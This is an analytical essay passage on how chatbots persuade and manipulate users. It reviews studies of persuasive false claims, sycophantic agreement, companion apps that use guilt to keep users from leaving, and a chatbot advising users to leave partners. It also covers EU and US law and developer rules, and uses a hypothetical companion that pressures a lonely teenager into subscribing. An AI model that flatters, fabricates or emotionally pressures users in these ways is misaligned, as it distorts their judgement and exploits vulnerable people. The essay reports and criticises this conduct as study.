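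This is less encouraging than it looks for anyone who hopes that AI will persuade people by rational means, because many of the claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model to check more than 466,000 claims, and human fact-checkers tested a sample of its ratings. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that a system combining the most persuasive features would move opinions by about 16 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be false.

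The false claims probably didn't make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't persuade more people. The number of claims mattered instead, with each additional claim associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. An accurate model that made as many claims might therefore have been just as persuasive.

When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims in a conversation. Conversations in the experiments averaged nine minutes, so at that length it would have made a claim about every 20 seconds. Nobody can properly assess a statistic about housing in 20 seconds while reading the next one, so this may not be rational persuasion even when the facts are right. The model persuaded people if they changed their minds because several of its arguments were good, but if they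 simply felt that anyone with so many facts must be right, its influence depended on their not checking the claims.

On the hidden-influence view, the model may have manipulated people who took it for a neutral source of information, but not those who could see that it was arguing for one side. The false claims gave people a worse basis for judgement, but Renzo's definition requires an intention to interfere, and the researchers had asked the model for high-quality facts, so he would probably call most of the false claims misinformation. The model that the researchers told to make things up is a clearer case of manipulation, even though the inventions didn't help it persuade people.

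The size of a change in people's opinions doesn't show whether the change was for the better. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI system lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In 2026 Costello and a larger group reported that language models could also be effective at convincing people of conspiracy theories. If the models were equally open about their aims in both cases, the two would be alike under the hidden-influence view. A definition based on interference could permit a sound argument that the moon landings happened and rule out a fabricated one that they didn't.

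One way to judge the direction of a chatbot's influence is to compare it with the effect of careful discussion. Shen and colleagues report that Luke Hewitt and two co-authors did this with 4,088 Americans and 65 policy proposals, using results from deliberative polls, in which people receive balanced information and discuss an issue before giving their views. The language models generally moved opinions in the same direction as the polls had. This comparison comes closer than most experiments to Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, although a model might still reach the same result by unfair means.

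### From an experiment to ordinary life

In these experiments, the researchers paid people to have short conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long, factual argument about politics with a chatbot, so their results may overestimate how much such a system could change public opinion outside a survey. But someone who asks a chatbot for help with a real purchase has a reason to keep talking, and may trust it more after it has given her good advice for months.

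The low stakes could also bias the results in either direction. People might resist more if they were spending their own savings, or less if they were frightened and needed an answer. Ethical rules kept the researchers from testing this. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition, so their results don't cover some of the people a manipulative adviser could hurt most.

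Results from one country may not apply in another. Akbulut and colleagues compared participants in India with those in Britain and with those in the United States on 12 measures, and 22 of the 24 comparisons showed a significant difference. In the policy and health studies, people in India were more willing to act on their final view, for example by giving up part of their payment, even though fewer of them had become firmer in their original view.

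The models are also getting old. Sabour and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues all used GPT-4o or older models. The other studies used newer models, but companies have since released more capable successors to those. A newer model might be more persuasive, or it might refuse more of the instructions. The experiments with secret instructions mostly show what a model can do when someone tells it to steer people. They provide less evidence about how often companies give such instructions, or about software like Lena's chatbot, which criticised her friends during a year of evening conversations without anyone telling it to.

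## What can long contact with a chatbot do to a person's values and judgement?

Lena would probably have forgotten a single remark that people with many friends are shallow, but she read remarks like it for a year, in conversations she enjoyed. Such long contact could shape what she cares about, as well as what she decides on one evening. Researchers have only recently begun to study this kind of influence, and so far they have measured moods, opinions and habits better than values.

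### How repetition might work

 

*Playing with the dials of belief*, by Morrin and co-authors, treats a chatbot's replies as testimony, like a witness's report. How far a person changes her mind depends on how reliable she takes the testimony to be. The paper suggests that a chatbot's settings (the "dials" of the title), such as its memory and its manner towards the user, change how much weight she gives its replies.

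A calculation with invented numbers shows why repetition could matter. Suppose Lena rates her friends' kindness at 70 out of 100, and the chatbot's remarks imply a rating of 40. If she gives her own view four times the weight of one remark, her new estimate is (4 × 70 + 40) ÷ 5, or 64. If the chatbot's warmth and good memory lead her to trust the remark as much as her own view, her estimate is 55. If she keeps the original weights but counts ten such remarks as ten separate pieces of evidence, her estimate falls to about 49. That would be a mistake, because hearing the same opinion ten times is hardly better evidence than hearing it once.

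Morrin and co-authors compare the settings to drugs that alter how the brain weighs social evidence. They also discuss patients whose delusions seem closely connected with long chatbot conversations, and place them at the far end of a range that begins with gradual drift in ordinary users. The paper offers this framework as a hypothesis and does not test it. The clinical cases can't show whether the delusions or the long conversations came first, since someone who is becoming ill may also start talking to a chatbot more.

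The theory assumes that Lena still has her own view to weigh against the chatbot's. She may not have one if she relies on the chatbot to form and maintain her beliefs, a habit that Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) call "belief offloading" in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*. Beliefs formed this way then affect how people act and what else they believe. If Lena asks the chatbot whether a friend was rude before she has thought about it herself, she has nothing to compare its answer with.

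### Constant agreement

AI researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users "sycophancy". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 language models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that every poster was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time on average.

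Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. After eight exchanges, people who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. In the paper's 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported that the flattering replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which may partly explain these effects.

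In two further experiments with imagined conflicts, these judgements did not differ significantly by whether the replies sounded warm or mechanical, or by whether people thought a human had written them. This is weak evidence against the idea that warmth makes a chatbot's words more influential, though warmth may matter more after months of contact than after one reply.

The measured effect of flattery also depends on what it is compared with. In the imagined conflicts, the non-flattering reply agreed with the Reddit readers that the person was in the wrong, so some of the difference may come from honest criticism making people more willing to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead compared flattery with a chatbot that neither agreed nor disagreed. In this single-conversation study of 1,099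 people, flattery did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. So flattery may do harm mainly by replacing criticism that a friend would have offered.

Agreement can also mislead someone who reasons carefully. Suppose you are trying to find the rule behind sequences of numbers, and you guess "even numbers going up" when the rule is really "any numbers going up". If you see only examples such as 2, 4, 6 and 8, 10, 12, you will grow more confident and never find your mistake. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a similar effect in a rule-discovery experiment, where a popular chatbot's default replies made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

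### Weeks of conversation

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran one of the few longer experiments. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which users had done, or were considering, something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreeing with them might harm them.

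By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). But they spent as much time with other people and did not differ in intellectual humility, roughly the readiness to accept that they might be wrong.

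These effects are small, and the study doesn't show how long they lasted. The lower satisfaction is still interesting, because nothing suggests that the participants' friends had changed. Ibrahim and colleagues think that easy understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge one another. If so, the chatbot had begun to affect what participants expected from friendship, which is closer to formative influence than a changed opinion would be. Participants also felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, even though the chatbot didn't remember earlier conversations. Memory evidently isn't necessary for this effect, though it might strengthen it.

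*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared repeated contact with a single conversation, using chatbots that varied in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. Repeated contact with a relationship-seeking chatbot raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 percentage points, while a single exposure had no effect a month later. The effect was greatest when the chatbot was only moderately relationship-seeking.

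People may also come to see an ordinary chatbot as a companion. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave 110 users of companion apps a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, they saw it much as they saw the companions they already had.

Some of this contact does people good. De Freitas and co-authors found that companion apps can relieve loneliness by making people feel heard. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users valued its agreement as support in difficult times, though others worried that constant agreement made people feel justified in cutting off relationships. AI companions are also not necessarily more addictive than other pastimes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or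 played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

### When the user says goodbye

The maker of a companion app usually earns more if users stay longer, and some apps make it awkward to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user of six apps, 200 times per app. Each time, it exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to these goodbyes used guilt, fear of missing out or another emotional tactic to delay the user. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to promote wellbeing, never used these tactics, so companion apps can evidently do without them.

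The researchers then had 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and send it a goodbye message. People who received an ordinary goodbye sent 0.23 more messages on average. Those who were told that the companion wanted to say one more thing before they left sent 3.6 more, and those who read "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" sent 0.93 more. Guilt didn't explain any of these increases. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger led some people to write back. In a sample of people who kept writing, three quarters said again that they wanted to leave.

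Participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so the experiment may underestimate how guilty someone would feel after a year. It also measured how long people stayed, without testing whether their values changed. A lonely boy who gets such messages every night might start to believe that a good friend never leaves first, but the experiment can't show whether this happens.

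### Handing over judgement

Some evidence comes from ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Anthropic employed some of the researchers. They looked for three dangers:

- The user might form false beliefs about reality.
- She might make value judgements that weren't authentically hers.
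- She might act against her own values.

In most cases they could measure only the potential for such harm. For example, a conversation had severe potential to distort values if the user systematically left moral judgements to Claude. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three, at about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. In some of these, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave.

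Asking for a moral opinion isn't harmful in itself, since people also ask friends and priests. The researchers therefore looked separately for signs of actual harm. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in about one conversation in 2,000 and had acted against their values in about one in 5,500. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once. A typical comment was "it wasn't me".

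They found no conversation in this sample in which a user's value judgements had become distorted. That is only weakly reassuring, because their method could not detect distortion unless users showed it in the same conversation. Someone who regrets sending a text message may come back and complain, but if a chatbot has changed what Lena values, she will probably think she has simply grown up and see no reason to complain.

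The ratings are also rough. Another Claude model produced them, and although more than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, the scale had only four levels. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for harm, so a company that trained its chatbot only to please users might make the problem worse.

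### Moods, opinions or values?

Psychologists often measure values by asking people how much they resemble short descriptions of others, such as someone who wants to be successful or someone who cares for those close to her. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave such a questionnaire to 200 American adults. In each of three rounds, participants read about a stranger's dilemma, wrote advice and answered questions about their own values. In the second round, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend anything.

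After the conversations, people gave more priority to personal interests, especially success and status, relative to their concern for others. On a six-point scale, this shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points larger than in the group that only read. By the next dilemma, which people considered without a chatbot, the difference had almost disappeared. The chatbots had probably changed which values were on people's minds rather than the values themselves, but the researchers might have concluded otherwise if they had stopped after the second questionnaire.

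In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, then had a chatbot argue for a more lenient or a stricter view of some of the acts. Average ratings of the acts it defended fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. Ratings of acts that people had not discussed in moral terms hardly changed.

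But the participants rated the same acts each time. In one case, a manager promoted a relative despite her poor work, and someone might learn an excuse for that manager without caring any less about fairness. The chatbot also argued towards the middle of the scale every time, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway, though the researchers report checks that ruled out drift as the explanation. The study shows that a conversation can change moral verdicts for at least two weeks, which is less than its title claims.

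To show a change in values, researchers would need to follow people for a year or more. They could first measure everyone's values several times to see how much they normally vary, then randomly assign people to a chatbot that remembers and agrees, a chatbot that does neither, or no chatbot. The last measurement should come months after the contact ends and use situations that nobody discussed with the chatbot. They should also measure mood, because someone who is depressed may say that nothing matters to her, then care about the same things as before when she recovers.

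Researchers should also look at choices that require giving something up. Lena might still tick "friendship is important to me" after leaving the choir, so it would help to know how she spends her Saturdays and what her friends have noticed. Such a study would need about 400 people in each group at the end to reliably detect a difference as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found in social satisfaction.

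It would be wrong to assign children to a chatbot that belittles their friends. With parents' consent, researchers could instead recruit young people who already use companion chatbots and turn off memory or flattery for a random half of them. A comparison group is especially important at this age because adolescents' values change even without a chatbot.

### Children and adolescents

The experiments above by Cheng, Ibrahim, De Freitas, Rahman and Teng and their colleagues all studied adults, but many teenagers use chatbots too. Ibrahim and colleagues cite survey evidence that 12% of American teenagers turn to chatbots for personal support. According to *I am here for you* (2025), a chatbot that talks as if it had a relationship with the user appeals to adolescents, especially those who are socially and emotionally vulnerable. The paper also cites research in which some adolescents, particularly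 those under 15, described chatbots as friends much like their human ones. These findings don't show how such chatbots affect the adolescents who use them. The paper also notes that young people who turn to chatbots for social support tend to be lonelier, but loneliness may be the reason they started.

More serious claims come from courts and regulators. In 2024 NBC News reported on a lawsuit alleging that Character.AI was responsible for a teenager's suicide. None of these experiments tests that allegation, and small average effects in adults don't refute it, since a product that has little effect on most people could still do terrible harm to a few. *Beyond Her* (2026) cites two warnings from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, in 2025 and 2026, that chatbots and AI companions put children at risk. A regulator may be right to issue a warning before the evidence is complete, but a warning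 doesn't show how large the risk is.

### Which tests for parents carry over?

Parents are allowed to shape a child's values partly because somebody has to, and partly because, as Swift argues, children need a close relationship with adults who have authority over them. Neither reason gives a software company the same permission. If a chatbot told Jonas to become a vegetarian, the company couldn't defend this as Marta could, by saying that he needed to know who his mother was and what she cared about.

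Hohl's conditions for parents apply better to chatbots, because most concern behaviour that others can check. A chatbot can encourage a child's questions, give accurate accounts of views it argues against, and leave room for other adults to influence her. Lena's chatbot failed the last condition when it disparaged her friends. A companion chatbot that pleads with a child not to log off comes close to punishing her for leaving.

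But a chatbot could meet all these conditions on any given evening and still steer the conversation towards whatever keeps a child online. Hohl's parent at least tries to convince the child of something he believes. With a chatbot, we also have to ask Klenk's question of why it produced one remark and not another. The child can't answer that by reading the conversation.

Habermas's hope that a grown child can ask her parents for their reasons only partly applies to a chatbot. At twenty, Lena might be able to read exactly what the chatbot wrote to her at thirteen, while few people can remember their parents' words that precisely. But she may find nobody who can explain why it wrote those things, or learn that the only reason was that such remarks kept her talking.

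A chatbot has an advantage over most parents because it can give reasons for as long as a child wants them, while a tired father may answer the tenth "why?" with "because I say so". The experiments in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) suggest that answering someone's particular doubts with evidence can change even stubborn beliefs. A boy who fears his parents' anger if he tells them he has stopped believing in God could also try out his arguments on a chatbot first.

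This advantage depends on the chatbot's willingness to disagree. Suppose Jonas writes on Monday that there is nothing wrong with eating his grandfather's chickens, and on Tuesday that it is cruel, and the chatbot praises his thinking both times. He remains free to hold either view, but the chatbot hasn't helped him decide between them.

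## Where do laws and AI developers draw the line?

A chatbot that praises Jonas on both days is unhelpful but probably breaks no law. Legislators have mostly targeted worse conduct, and their rules tend to combine elements of several philosophical definitions of manipulation.

The European Union's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation by AI systems since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) protects everyone from certain techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are easier to exploit because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the fullest official explanation the same month, in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. It wants regulators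 to read the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

### The two bans, element by element

A regulator has to establish every element in the relevant column, and a plausible causal link between them.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
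| Objective or effect | Materially distorts someone's behaviour | Materially distorts someone's behaviour |
| Impaired decision | Appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision, leading to a decision the person would not otherwise have made | No such requirement |
| Harm | Causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to |

The Commission's first draft of the law mentioned only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament had manipulative and deceptive techniques added. The draft was close to Susser and colleagues' view of manipulation as hidden influence. The final ban also covers influence that people notice but can't control or resist, which is more like the pressure that Faden and her co-authors described.

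The European Commission says "purposefully" can cover manipulative techniques that nobody meant a system to use, such as those it learned from its training data, even though the word seems to require an intention. The ban doesn't apply if the behaviour is incidental and the provider took suitable precautions. So the rule resembles the view that an algorithm is manipulative if its designer was careless.

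The Commission explains that to make an informed decision, a person must know her options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may be affecting her behaviour. This is a little like Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions. But Tarsney's test is whether the person would regard her choice as worse on reflection, while the test in the Act is whether she would have made it at all.

Significant harm may be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe it is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether it builds up. One of its examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. It contrasts this with an app that also imitates a human being and keeps users engaged but isn't likely to cause unhealthy dependence. Only the first would be illegal, even if both sent the same messages.

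Whether the Act forbids a form of manipulation therefore depends on harm, but harm does not define manipulation. The Commission also describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban doesn't cover it, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. If the smokers don't know about the techniques, Susser and colleagues would still say that the chatbot's makers had manipulated them.

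### What the Commission counts as persuasion

Under the guidelines, lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but the persuader must be open about the system's aims, give relevant and accurate information, and leave people able to assess it. Personalised recommendations count as persuasion if users can see how they work and can control them. A system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers more expensive products when they are most likely to buy is manipulative.

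Consent can change whether a technique counts as manipulative. The Commission imagines a language course that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn faster, and says this isn't manipulative if users know about the techniques and freely agree to them. Wilkinson makes much the same point about nudges.

The Commission adds that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties and benefits them both, which would be too strict as a definition. Rick can persuade Valerie to donate by only giving her reasons, yet she ends up with less money and he may gain nothing. The Commission's emphasis on openness is more sensible, though labels made little difference in the experiment with sponsored books.

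### A subscription for a lonely girl

Suppose Ella is fifteen, and her best friend moved away in the spring. Every night she talks to Robin, an AI companion in an app with a free trial. She has told Robin that people always leave her. She subscribes for €12 a month after Robin writes, on the last evening of the trial, that it doesn't want to be one more friend she loses but will be gone at midnight unless she pays.

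It is easy to show that the app used a manipulative technique. Robin's message plays on a fear that Ella had confided, and the Commission says manipulative techniques typically exploit such weaknesses. Saying that nobody wrote the message would be a poor defence if the company's software kept using such lines because they sold subscriptions. The message was also deceptive if the company would in fact have stored Robin's memories for a year in case Ella came back.

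A regulator can show distortion without knowing exactly what went on in Ella's mind. It can ask how the message would affect an average member of the group it was aimed at, or look at Ella individually if the message was tailored to her. The company's own tests might be enough to show distortion. If 8% of teenagers subscribed after a plain reminder and 20% after Robin's farewell, the farewell probably changed many decisions.

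Under Article 5(1)(a), the company could reply that Ella's decision was informed, since she knew the price and knew that Robin was software. Article 5(1)(b) removes this defence, because the Commission thinks children are already less able to make informed decisions. But then the weakness has to be due to her age, and loneliness isn't enough, because anyone may feel it. The regulator could argue that a fifteen-year-old becomes attached to a chatbot more easily than an adult does, as the Commission says of children in general. If the company's forty-year-old customers responded to the same message just as often, Article 5(1)(a) might fit better, and the company could again argue that Ella's decision was informed.

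Significant harm is the hardest element to prove. Neither losing €12 nor having one miserable evening is significant. The guidelines help the regulator somewhat, because they accept that psychological harm can accumulate, that an effect that would be minor in an adult may be significant in a child, and that harm need only be reasonably likely. But Ella was lonely before she downloaded the app. If she sleeps badly and stops seeing people in the autumn, the cause may be Robin or her friend's departure, and the Commission excludes harm from outside causes that the company couldn't foresee or control. Experiments that followed adults for a few weeks wouldn't settle which it was.

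Ella's message alone probably doesn't break the AI Act. A regulator would have a much stronger case with records of thousands of teenagers who withdrew from their friends after subscribing. The message may still break EU consumer law, which forbids misleading and aggressive selling whether or not it causes significant harm.

### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but seems to have left these two bans unchanged. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the amendments, lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, more central enforcement by the EU's AI Office, and a new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the new ban has applied since 2 December.

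Two proposals would matter more to Ella, though neither is law yet. In September the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would cover both general chatbots and "AI companions". Mondaq's *The EU's KIDS Act* describes companions as systems designed for sustained, personalised interaction that simulates or facilitates a relationship. Providers would have to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways likely to make minors emotionally dependent (Zarkos, 2026, *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*). They would also have to test for risks to children's wellbeing and development before release. A regulator wouldn't first have to show distorted behaviour and significant harm, as it must under the AI Act.

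This rule comes closest to dealing with slow change. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises always to be there. Each message looks harmless, but after some months she may rely on the companion instead of on people. Dependence is hard to tell from ordinary attachment, since comforting a lonely teenager is what makes a companion useful. Roeingh suggests some warning signs, such as a chatbot getting upset when the child leaves or presenting itself as irreplaceable, both of which Robin does.

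By default, chatbots also couldn't use what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, except for safety. That would have kept Robin from using Ella's fear of being left. Without the exception, a chatbot might not know that a child had spoken of suicide the night before.

But a chatbot can change a person's values without making her dependent on it. Lena might have picked up her contempt for sociable people from a chatbot she could easily have given up. If it never pretended to be her friend, the rule on relationships might not apply to it.

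The other proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, came in November. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would ban traders from running an online interface that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Ella's lawyers would no longer have to prove significant harm, so the dispute would be about whether Robin's farewell was manipulation. The proposal would also count people as vulnerable after a misfortune serious enough to impair their judgement. A recent bereavement might qualify, but a friend's moving away probably wouldn't. The Commission had considered a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on such advertising doesn't contain one.

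Regulators would still have to find out what chatbots say. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, points out that much of the harm happens in private conversations and affects some users far more than others. Studying it in a clinic would be harder still, because the chatbot would then count as a medical device. Goutbeek proposes independent safety ratings for companion chatbots, modelled on European crash tests for cars. Such ratings seem a good way to catch a chatbot that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye, since testers can provoke that in an afternoon, but influence that takes a year would be harder to catch.

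### American states and free speech

American states have mostly begun with disclosure and safety. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think it was. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is software and that they should take a break. It must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for suicidal users, as well as regular reminders for users of any age.

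These reminders reflect the idea that manipulation depends on concealment, but they disclose very little. Ella knows that Robin is software. She doesn't know that it mentioned losing friends because such messages sell subscriptions, and Susser and colleagues would want her to be told. If she talks to Robin for forty minutes a night, she won't see the three-hour reminder. An early version of the California bill would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals to keep people using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision.

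Washington's House Bill 2225, from 2026, deals with manipulation more directly by listing techniques that companies should keep companion chatbots from using on minors. These include simulating distress when a child wants to leave and presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. That describes Robin's message almost exactly. Like Sunstein's proposed legal right, the bill begins with particular practices, so a company can look for a tactic that isn't on the list.

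Laws like this face the objection that they violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. People may lawfully flatter one another, try to make each other feel guilty and tell each other that they will be lonely. American courts have never treated manipulative speech as a separate category that the government may ban, and a law against messages that stir up certain feelings seems to regulate speech based on its content. Such a law might also apply to a novel, a sermon or a charity appeal.

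A law meant to protect children can still be unconstitutional. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies didn't show that the games caused harm. A state that restricted chatbots based on today's evidence might face the same problem.

The objection is weaker when the chatbot is selling something. The government can forbid misleading commercial speech, and Robin's message is an advertisement that falsely suggests a friend is about to disappear. A chatbot's words also may not have the same protection as a person's. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, declined at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. That doesn't settle the question, since people have a right to hear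 and read speech as well as to produce it. A law against pleading with children to buy subscriptions seems fairly safe. A law against telling Lena that sociable people are shallow would be much harder to defend, because that is an opinion a novelist would be free to publish.

### What developers ask of their models

Companies can set stricter rules for their own models than a government could impose. In January 2026, Anthropic published a document it calls a constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave. Under it, Claude may try to change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is "accurate and relevant", and it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a sign that something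 has gone wrong.

The rule on emotion is close to Noggle's 1996 definition, under which emotions should fit the facts. A chatbot could tell a smoker that his daughter is frightened for him, if she is. The point about disclosure is closer to Susser and colleagues' definition and to Baier's test for trust. Together, the two cover more than either definition alone, since a guilt trip may be open and still appeal to guilt that nobody ought to feel.

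The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, bars a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and emphasising facts selectively, which would cover the selective argument of Gorin's medical researcher. The Spec has rules against flattery, but no test for emotional appeals as specific as Anthropic's. A model's own agenda is also only part of the problem, since the chatbots that promoted sponsored books were pursuing a seller's agenda.

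Anthropic addresses that problem by limiting what businesses may do with Claude. They can restrict the topics it discusses or give it another name, but they may not use it to manipulate users against their own interests, for example through false urgency. Robin's midnight deadline would break this rule. The company behind Robin could still build it on another developer's model.

Both companies also discuss dependence. Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to. OpenAI wants its models to support users' ties to other people, even when a user thinks of the model as a companion. The December version added principles for teenagers that encourage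 offline support. Either company's rules would count against a chatbot that belittled Lena's friends.

The two documents largely agree on how a model should treat users' own reasoning. Both companies want their models to help people think questions through and reach their own conclusions. Anthropic also worries that, because Claude talks to so many people, even a slight push towards its own opinions could affect a whole society.

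Written rules don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. Sharma and colleagues found that in December 2025 Claude was still telling some users to leave their partners. Goutbeek warns that AI companies have already weakened voluntary commitments under financial pressure, and a company that earns money from users' attachment will face such pressure to weaken its rules on dependence.

Slow change is a problem for these rules too. Asking what Lena would endorse on reflection runs into the same trouble as Tarsney's test. Disclosure looks more promising, since it would be embarrassing to admit that a remark about shallow people was there to keep her online. But a model may be unable to identify this as the reason for its remarks. If training rewarded whatever kept users talking, the model might produce the opinion with no hidden plan to disclose. The people who chose what to reward are the ones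 who could tell Lena the reason, so she needs a rule about how companies train their models.
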